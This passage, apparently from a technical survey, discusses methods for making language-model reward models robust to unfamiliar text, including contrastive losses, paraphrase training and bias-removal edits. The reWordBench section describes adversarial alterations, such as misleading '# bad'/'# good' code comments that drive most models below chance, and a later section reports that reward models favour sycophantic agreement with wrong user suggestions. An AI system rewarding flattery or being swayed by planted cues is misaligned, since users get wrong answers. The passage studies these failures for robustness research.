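To see which pairs would settle the weight on apologies, take the colleague's complaint about the slides again. Four possible replies are:

- Plain fix: "I'll redo the slides tonight"
- Apology and fix: "sorry, my bad, I'll redo the slides tonight"
- Apology only: "sorry, my bad, those are last year's figures"
- Neither: "those are last year's figures"

Let w₁ now be the weight on fixing the problem and w₂ the weight on apologising. The table gives the loss of the three reward models from the earlier example on three possible training pairs.

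| Pair and label | Size of margin | (3, 0) | (1.5, −1.5) | (0, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fix beats apology only | w₁ − w₂ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Apology and fix beats apology only | w₁ | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Plain fix ties with apology and fix | w₂ (sign ignored) | 0.69 | 0.95 | 1.55 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues' recipe would produce the pair in the top row by adding an apology to the rejected reply "those are last year's figures". All three models fit this pair equally well. The middle pair is like Crome's, with the promise removed from a good reply and the apology left in place. It reveals the fault in the model that rewards only apologies. The bottom pair varies only the apology, so it pushes w₂ directly towards zero.

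Crome can produce a similar tie without rewriting anything, by pairing the responses with an unrelated question. The "apology only" and "neither" responses are both useless as answers to "What is the capital of Peru?", and the margin between them is again w₂. But a real reward model could learn to give apologies no weight under unrelated questions and still penalise them when they are appropriate.

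A tie may also be the wrong label. If 60% of people prefer the version with the apology, the best value of w₂ is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and labeling the pair a tie would make the model undervalue apologies. The label should therefore come from people who receive such messages. The two versions differ in length, and "my bad" is slang, so a fuller test would include a formal apology and a plain reply of the same length.

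Researchers don't always know which trait to vary. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to find its own mistakes. One language model writes good replies, using the reward model's scores to choose words that lead to a low score. Another writes bad replies that score highly. Adding the misjudged replies to the training data with the right labels generally made reward models more robust to changes such as misspelling and repetition, without lowering their ordinary accuracy. But REFORM can only find failures in text that its language models are likely to write, which may not include casual human apologies.

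### Practising on several kinds of text

Meta-learning trains a model on several tasks to prepare it for a new one. *Generalizing Reward Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Preference Learning* (Jia, 2024) applied it to reward models, using positive reviews from four Amazon product categories and questions from 18 Reddit communities. Each category or community served once as the unfamiliar data, for 22 tests in all.

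In each round, the method picks a training community and tunes a policy on example answers from it. The reward model decides how much each answer counts:

weight of an answer = e^(score / β)

With β = 2, an answer that scores 2 counts 2.7 times as much as one that scores 0. The method then checks whether the tuned policy gives higher probabilities to the answers the community preferred, and adjusts the reward model to reduce errors. The reward model therefore learns to give scores that produce good policies in many communities.

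The resulting policies picked the preferred text in unfamiliar data 86% of the time for reviews and 75% for Reddit answers. GPT-4 also compared the policies' answers with the ones that Reddit users had preferred. The policies won 66.9% of these comparisons on average across the six groups of held-out communities, while ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward model trained on the same mixture of communities, won 60.3%. This suggests that the way a model learns from varied data can matter, in addition to the data itself.

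The Reddit test is unusually relevant because people wrote the answers in the preference data. But Jia let the policy train on example answers from the held-out communities, withholding only their preferences, so those communities were not completely new to it. A company might likewise collect workplace messages without asking anyone to rate them. GPT-4 may also favour machine-written answers over human ones, although that would affect all the methods in the comparison.

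A related method deals with the shift that a policy causes as it trains. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, noticed that a reward model's scores for different replies move closer together during training. Their method, MetaRM, samples several new replies to each prompt and measures how far apart the scores are, essentially as the average over pairs of

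1 / (1 + e^−|rᵢ − rⱼ|)

where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two scores. The measure is 0.52 for scores of 2.0 and 2.1, and 0.95 for scores of 2.0 and 5.0. MetaRM takes a trial step that spreads the scores out, works out from there how to fit the old preference pairs better, and applies that correction to the original model. It needs no new human labels.

On Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, human judges preferred the trained policy to the starting model in 44% of comparisons after one round of this procedure, 69% after three and 65% after four. For summaries, the rate peaked at 77% in the fourth round and then fell to 69%. In a test on data from other sources, the method beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 39% to 18% for helpfulness and 40% to 26% for harmlessness, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

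These are good results for a method without new labels, but a model can spread scores further apart without ranking replies correctly. If "sorry, my bad" and "I apologise for the mistake" are equally good, widening the gap between their scores could add to the oversensitivity that Viswanathan and colleagues described. Dou and colleagues found that accuracy on the old preference data stayed about the same, but they did not measure accuracy on the new replies.

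### When wider data brings new problems

New data sources introduce their own shortcuts, such as the names of Reddit communities and, in PRISM, the traces of source models that Verhoeven and colleagues found.

Combining datasets can create new spurious correlations. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports that raters in PRISM tended to prefer polite replies, while raters in general chatbot arena data did not. The datasets also differ in formatting. The paper's relevance score for bold and italic text, which reflects how often the trait distinguishes two replies, is 0.60 in the arena data and 0.02 in PRISM. A reward model trained on both could learn that politeness matters only when there is no formatting. It would then apply PRISM's preference for politeness to text messages, which also lack formatting, and perhaps score a blunt but friendly reply too low.

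Raters may also dislike casual language, in which case adding more raters would reinforce the problem. *HumT DumT* (2025) reports that people generally preferred replies with a less human-like tone. "How can I help you?" counts as more human-like than "State your query." The difference was largest in PRISM, where preferred replies were about 4% less human-like. The paper's worked example contradicts this by giving the preferred replies the higher human-likeness score, presumably by mistake.

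A 4% difference is small, and other data also suggest weak effects. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined Anthropic's HH-RLHF and found that length, sentiment and politeness each had little influence on people's choices. Chosen replies averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Refusals did not clearly distinguish chosen replies from rejected ones either. These averages make a strong general dislike of informality unlikely, but chatbots wrote the replies, so truly casual ones were probably too rare to affect the averages.

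PRISM's raters also knew they were talking to a machine. *HumT DumT* suggests that people may prefer a less human-like tone because it seems less deceptive. That reason doesn't apply when a colleague says "my bad", so a reward model could predict the raters' choices perfectly and still be wrong about the colleague's message. Correcting that error would require comparisons in which people judge the messages as coming from another person.

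## Trials of contrastive learning and other training objectives

New comparisons are expensive to collect, so researchers have also tried to make better use of the ones they have. Some change the training objective, or loss, and others edit the finished model. Several groups have tried contrastive learning, which is meant to help a reward model represent the differences between replies more clearly, so that it can judge unfamiliar replies better.

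### How contrastive learning works

Contrastive learning trains a model to give similar hidden states to texts that belong together and different hidden states to texts that don't. Each example has an anchor, a positive (a text that should match the anchor) and one or more negatives (texts that shouldn't). The usual measure of similarity depends on the angle between two hidden states. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The loss is

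loss = −ln [e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + Σ e^(s₋/τ))]

where s₊ is the similarity between the anchor and the positive, each s₋ is the similarity between the anchor and a negative, and τ is a constant called the temperature. The fraction can be read as the probability of picking the positive out of a line-up.

Suppose the anchor is "I apologise for the mistake, and I will redo it tonight" and the positive is "sorry, my bad, I'll redo it tonight". The positive has a similarity of 0.9 to the anchor. The two negatives are a courteous paragraph that contains no promise, with a similarity of 0.85, and a soup recipe, with a similarity of 0.1. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss is ln(1 + e^−0.5 + e^−8), or about 0.47. If training lowers the courteous paragraph's similarity from 0.85 to 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.001.

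The temperature controls how much the closest negatives matter. At a temperature of 0.1, the paragraph initially adds about 1,800 times as much to the sum as the recipe does, so almost all of the training goes toward separating the paragraph from the anchor. At 1, the paragraph would add only about twice as much.

With a single negative, the contrastive loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with similarities in place of scores. Lambert calls the ordinary reward model loss contrastive because it depends only on the difference between two scores. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) gives conditions under which a preference loss equals a well-known contrastive loss, though for scoring sequences of actions, not text. In practice, the ordinary loss needs a person to choose between two replies, while the contrastive terms described below need only a rule for deciding which texts match.

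### Adding a contrastive term to the preference loss

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, proposed contrastive learning to help reward models generalise to unfamiliar text. They were also concerned about wrong labels, so they trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the ten margins for every training pair. The average was negative for about 25% of the pairs, which means the models still tended to favour the rejected reply after training on them. On held-out data, GPT-4 agreed with the human label for 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average margins and only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. A contrastive term doesn't use these labels, so errors in them can't affect it.

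Several of the same researchers published a fuller test, *Improving Discriminative Capability of Reward Models in RLHF Using Contrastive Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), at a conference. The paper starts from a two-dimensional map of a reward model's hidden states, on which the chosen and rejected replies overlapped heavily. The researchers suspected that this overlap made the replies hard to tell apart.

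To make a positive, they ran the same reply through the model twice with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, so the two hidden states differed slightly. The negatives were the other replies in the same training batch. In a second version, they contrasted differences instead, subtracting the rejected reply's hidden state from the chosen one's. They also tried a method that sorts hidden states into clusters and trains the model to predict the cluster of one copy from the other. In each case,

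total loss = preference loss + β × contrastive loss

where β sets the weight of the new term. The table shows the accuracy of reward models built on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The first two datasets are familiar. The other two are WebGPT, which compares answers to questions, and SHP, the corpus of Reddit comments.

| Training | HH-RLHF | Summaries | WebGPT | SHP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.7% | 73.2% | 60.2% | 52.1% |
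| Dropout copies of replies | 74.6% | 73.5% | 60.4% | 53.7% |
| Dropout copies of differences | 73.8% | 73.4% | 62.1% | 54.3% |
| Clusters of replies | 74.1% | 73.8% | 62.8% | 53.1% |
| Clusters of differences | 73.6% | 73.1% | 62.1% | 53.5% |

All four methods improved accuracy on both unfamiliar datasets, by up to 2.6 points. The largest gain on familiar data was 0.9 points, not much more than the 0.6-point spread that Eisenstein and colleagues found between reward models that differed only in their random seeds. The new map showed less overlap between chosen and rejected replies, but accuracy hardly changed, so overlap was probably not the main obstacle to higher accuracy.

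The preference loss in these experiments also included the dropout copies, so some of the gain may come from training on slightly varied inputs rather than from the contrastive term.

The SHP column also covers the direction of transfer that Pukdee and colleagues left out, from assistant replies to Reddit comments. The model trained on assistant conversations predicted which comments people preferred with 52.1% accuracy, barely better than chance, and the best contrastive method raised this to 54.3%. Reddit votes are hard to predict, so the low accuracy doesn't prove that the model misunderstands human writing, but contrastive learning didn't solve the problem.

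Policies trained on the new reward models did somewhat better. The policy whose reward model used dropout copies of replies was compared with one trained on the ordinary reward model. It won 35% of the comparisons on helpfulness and lost 21%. On harmlessness it won 66% and lost 7%, but policies from the other three methods won only 9% to 23%. Chen and colleagues call their choice of method a preliminary attempt, and they didn't vary the model's size.

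### Other changes to the loss

*Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a small network added to a trained reward model. The network learns which scores are plausible for a given hidden state, using altered scores as negative examples, then moves each new score towards the most plausible value. *CLIPO* (2026) applies contrastive learning to the policy instead of the reward model, making the hidden states of successful solutions to problems with checkable answers more similar. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) adds a measure of semantic alignment to the Bradley-Terry loss. Two Gemma models trained this way gained over 4% on Chat Hard, the part of RewardBench where the differences between replies are subtle.

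A simpler change is label smoothing, which treats every label as possibly wrong:

loss = −(1 − α) ln p − α ln(1 − p)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice. Unlike the ordinary loss, this loss is lowest at a finite margin, where p = 1 − α. With α = 0.05, that margin is about 2.9. Wang and colleagues found that smoothing helped most on the pairs with the strongest preferences. Without it, the training loss on those pairs quickly fell to zero and the model learned surface patterns.

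*Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes experiments with several more losses, including one that gives extra weight to pairs the model ranks wrongly or by a small margin.

None of these margin-based losses can distinguish between the three reward models in the two-feature example, because all three have the same margin on every training pair. Real data also suggest that large margins are not enough for good transfer. In the transfer experiment by Pukdee and colleagues, the two corpora with many safety comparisons produced reasonably large margins but transferred worse than the Reddit comments, because they covered the test replies poorly.

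### Whether a reply answers this prompt

Another way to reuse existing data is to pair a prompt with a reply written for a different prompt. In *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a test called Contrast Instructions from pairs of prompts that look alike but need different replies. In one pair, the first prompt asks for the primary colours in subtractive colour models and the second asks for those in additive models. A reward model should prefer "cyan, magenta, and yellow" for the first and "red, green, and blue" for the second.

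In a workplace example, a colleague might write "the slides show last year's figures" or ask "do the slides show last year's figures?" The reply "sorry, my bad, I'll redo it tonight" suits the statement, and "yes, all of them" suits the question. A model that scores a reply mostly by how it sounds will rank the two replies in the same order for both messages.

Shen and colleagues drew their prompts from four datasets and used two measures. Response consistency is the share of cases in which the right reply scores higher than the other under the same prompt. Instruction consistency is the share in which a reply scores higher under its own prompt than under the other prompt.

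| Scorer | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary reward model | 53.6% | 49.4% |
| With both of the researchers' changes | 57.3% | 54.1% |
| People | 82.8% | 81.7% |

The ordinary models, built on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, averaged 75.6% on normal test pairs from the same datasets. The human figures come from three of the researchers, who judged 100 examples.

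The low instruction consistency may not be a fault, because the scores include an arbitrary constant that can differ between prompts. The low response consistency is a real failure, because both replies share a prompt and therefore the same constant. It occurs because both replies in an ordinary preference pair attempt to answer the same prompt, so the model gets little training in detecting a good reply to a different question.

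One change replaces words in the training replies with synonyms and keeps the most distinctive of five versions. The other averages a reply's score with the scores of very similar training examples. Together they closed only about an eighth of the gap with people in response consistency.

One of the four datasets consists of tweets and their paraphrases, so it contains casual human writing. The ordinary model trained on it had a response consistency of 60.1%, the highest of the four. Casual language doesn't seem to be unusually hard for a reward model trained on it.

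Shen and colleagues also trained a reward model directly on contrasting prompts from Stack Exchange and used it to train a policy. Human raters preferred this policy's answers in 42.2% of comparisons and those of a policy trained with the ordinary reward model in 31.1%, and were unsure about the rest. The answers were more useful but hardly more factual. The reward model's accuracy on normal test pairs had not improved, so that accuracy did not reflect a change that mattered to users.

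### Rewording a benchmark

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models keep their rankings when the text changes but the right answer doesn't. They altered RewardBench items in 28 ways. Some alterations, such as adding quotation marks or telling the model to ignore part of the prompt, follow a template. Others, such as paraphrasing, adding typing errors, or turning text into speech and back, imitate natural variation. The rest target programming, mathematics or safety.

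They tested seven models with a scoring layer and three language models that compare replies directly. The table shows the accuracy of one model of each kind before and after some of the alterations.

| Alteration | Skywork reward model, 8B | Skywork comparison model, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Into Spanish and back, five times | 90% → 75% | 92% → 79% |
| Into speech and back | 91% → 77% | 92% → 82% |
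| Typing errors in 30% of words | 91% → 87% | 92% → 90% |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Misleading comments in code | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |

In the last row, Wu and colleagues added "# bad" after each line of the correct program and "# good" after each line of the wrong one. Eight of the ten models then fell below 50%, which is worse than guessing. This alteration was designed to mislead the models, but a human reader cannot even see the change to lookalike letters.

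Fluent paraphrases hurt the performance of both models in the table more than frequent typing errors did. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the language model that wrote the paraphrases may sometimes have changed the meaning. The paraphrasing may also have given the chosen and rejected replies the same style, removing clues that the reward models had relied on. This second explanation is plausible because Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models pick up traces of which model wrote a reply.

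Of the seven models with a scoring layer, the one that did best on the original text also lost first place under 18 of the 28 alterations.

### Training paraphrases to score alike

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give a reply and its paraphrase similar scores. They used HelpSteer2, in which people rate each reply instead of choosing between two. If s is the human rating, y the reply and y′ the paraphrase, the loss is

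loss = (r(y) − s)² + α(r(y) − r(y′))²

with α = 10. Suppose people rate a formal apology 3.0, the model scores it 2.8, and its casual version scores 1.8. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 10, so training would mainly close the gap between the two versions. Like Crome's artificial ties, the second term discourages any gap, in either direction.

The next table compares this model with an ordinary one trained on the same data. "Altered" is the average over the alterations that apply to each part of RewardBench.

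| Part of RewardBench | Original, ordinary | Original, paraphrase-trained | Altered, ordinary | Altered, paraphrase-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, the loss of accuracy caused by the alterations fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points. More than half of this reduction came from the new model being 4.2 points less accurate on the original text, while its accuracy on altered text rose by 3.6 points. On safety items, the new model was less accurate on both original and altered text.

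More surprisingly, paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy on Chat Hard by almost as much for the paraphrase-trained model (6.4 points) as for the ordinary model (6.6 points). The paraphrase-trained model also started lower, so its accuracy on paraphrases was about 60%, against 64% for the ordinary model. Most of the training's benefit on Chat Hard appeared on alterations that the model had never trained on. Wu and colleagues regard this wider benefit as the method's main strength, and argue that accuracy on altered text is the better guide to quality because models may be overfitted to the original benchmark.

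Each reward model picked the best of 64 replies, and the judge, Llama 3 70B, preferred the new model's pick in up to 59% of cases. When the two picks were almost the same length, it still preferred the new model's in 52% to 58% of cases. Llama 3 70B had also generated the paraphrases used in training, so it may have favoured a reward model trained on its own wording.

### Keeping scores centred on zero

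Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace poor generalisation to the size of the hidden states. The score of an explicit reward model can be written as

score = |u| × |h| × cos ψ

where |u| is the length of the list of learned weights, treated as an arrow, |h| is the length of the hidden state, and ψ is the angle between them. In their experiments, |u| stayed close to 1 throughout training. The model widened its margins partly by stretching the hidden states apart, and the lengths became more and more uneven. An unfamiliar reply whose hidden state happens to be very long can then get an extreme score.

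Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the preference loss:

penalty = λ × (average of all the scores in the batch)²

Four scores of 5, 3, 1 and −1 average 2, so the penalty is 4λ. Subtracting 2 from each score removes the penalty without changing any margin. Extreme scores can still avoid the penalty, since 10 and −10 also average zero. But Hong and colleagues found that hidden-state lengths varied less in models trained with the penalty.

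They tested these models on familiar and unfamiliar prompts, each paired with replies from familiar and unfamiliar language models. The penalty improved accuracy in all four combinations. In a model with 8 billion parameters and better training data, it improved accuracy on difficult RM-Bench items by more than 5%. A policy trained on the resulting reward model wrote replies that were 40% shorter and won 7% more often on a standard chat benchmark.

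The unfamiliar replies came from four other chat models, so the experiment is about differences between assistants. The benefit may also depend on the setting. *BaseReward* (2025) describes a similar penalty for a reward model that handles both images and text. That penalty applies to the sum of the two scores in each pair instead of the batch average, and the final recipe leaves it out.

### Removing a bias from a finished model

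Editing a trained model avoids the cost of retraining. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, collect examples with and without some trait, such as an expression of doubt, and average the hidden states of each group. The difference between the averages, scaled to a length of 1, gives a direction p that represents the trait. They then remove that direction from every hidden state before the scoring layer uses it:

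h_new = h − α(p · h)p

Here p · h measures how far the hidden state points in that direction, and α = 1 removes the direction completely. They call this mechanistic reward shaping.

They tested removing the direction on five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. In a test similar to the phrase tests described earlier, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer stated with doubt. Removing the direction reduced both faults. After the edit, the models still preferred direct answers when they had ranked the answers correctly, but preferred doubtful ones when they had not.

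The edit also reduced biases about length and the position of an answer in a list. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before the edits and between 69.3% and 70.1% after them. Fein and colleagues conclude that the edits don't significantly harm accuracy, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points.

Removing the direction completely can also destroy useful information. In another test, the reward models chose "low", "medium" or "high" as the confidence stated with an answer. For one Skywork model, the correlation between the chosen confidence and the answer's correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 after the removal. For another, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13, although removing only half of the direction left the correlation unchanged.

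This method did not resolve two biases: sycophancy and a preference for the style of particular language models. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models favoured agreeing with it in 24% to 63% of cases, even though they had picked the right answer without the suggestion. Removing the direction for agreement made them less likely to favour correct suggestions as well as wrong ones. Scores also correlated with how typical a reply was of one language model compared with others, with correlations of up to 0.4 in absolute value. Fein and colleagues offer no fix for this style bias.

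An apology to a complaining colleague may fall between the easy and the hard cases. "Sorry" is a fixed phrase, like the expression of doubt, so a single direction might capture much of its effect. But saying "my bad" also accepts the complaint, which is right only if the complaint is correct. Casual register and dialect seem more like a model's style because they affect the whole text.

The two-feature example shows how such an edit could affect the scoring of apologies. Suppose "correct" and "apologises" have separate directions, and the edit removes the second. The model with weights (1.5, −1.5) becomes (1.5, 0), and the probability that it prefers a correct apology to a reply with neither feature rises from 0.50 to 0.82. But the model with weights (0, −3) becomes (0, 0) and gives every reply the same score, because it never learned to reward correctness.

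*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) prepares edits to a reward model's scoring layer for traits such as length, confidence and sycophancy. For a new dataset, the method selects the edits for the traits that most affect the scores, without data on which replies people prefer. Averaged over five reward models, accuracy rose by 8.3 points on the hard items in RM-Bench and by 18.0 points on pairs in which style and human preference conflict. On those pairs, one model built on Mistral improved from 20.3% to 56.1%.

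This selection needs no labels, so a developer could run it on a collection of workplace messages. However, it can only correct traits that someone has put on the list, and it may be appropriate for some traits to affect the scores strongly.

### Whether a new objective can replace missing language

The contrastive methods produced small gains on unfamiliar data, so a better objective can help somewhat. But Chen and colleagues made their positive pairs by running the same words through the model twice. This trains the model to match "sorry, my bad, I'll redo it tonight" with itself, but not to relate it to a formal apology.

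Contrastive learning could even be counterproductive. If a casual apology and a formal one are in the same batch, the method treats each as a negative for the other. With a similarity of 0.98 between two copies of the casual apology, 0.9 between the casual and formal apologies, and a temperature of 0.1, the loss is about 0.37. Training would reduce it by moving the two apologies apart, although they mean the same thing. The penalty that Le and colleagues used to keep hidden states close to their pretrained values avoids this problem, but it can't add language missing from the training data either.

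A contrastive term needs no preference labels, so developers could apply it to human messages that were never part of a comparison, though none of these studies did. The reward model might learn to represent casual messages more distinctly, but it would not learn which ones people prefer.

Training on paraphrases addresses the problem more directly if the paraphrases include casual and dialect versions. Wu and colleagues' experiment included few of these, because the researchers instructed the language model to maintain the style of the original. A suitable training set would pair formal replies with casual versions, ideally written by people. Rule-based translations like those Mire and colleagues used would be risky, because some garble the reply. Training a model to score the garbled versions like the originals would teach it to overlook real faults.

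The paraphrase penalty also transfers what the model has learned about the first version of a text to the second, including its errors. If the model scores formal apologies too low, the penalty will lower its scores for casual ones to the same level.

The penalty can also erase differences that people care about. Suppose annotators rate both versions of an apology, and the casual one averages a full point higher when the reply goes to a friend. If the loss includes both ratings and the paraphrase penalty, it is lowest when the gap between the scores is

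1 / (1 + 2α)

With α = 10, this is about 0.05 points, so almost all of the preference disappears. The same would happen to a preference for the formal version in a letter to a client. A smaller α would preserve more of the difference but also more of any unfair bias. Developers could instead apply the penalty only to versions that people have judged equally good in the same conversation, but they would still need human comparisons of casual messages.
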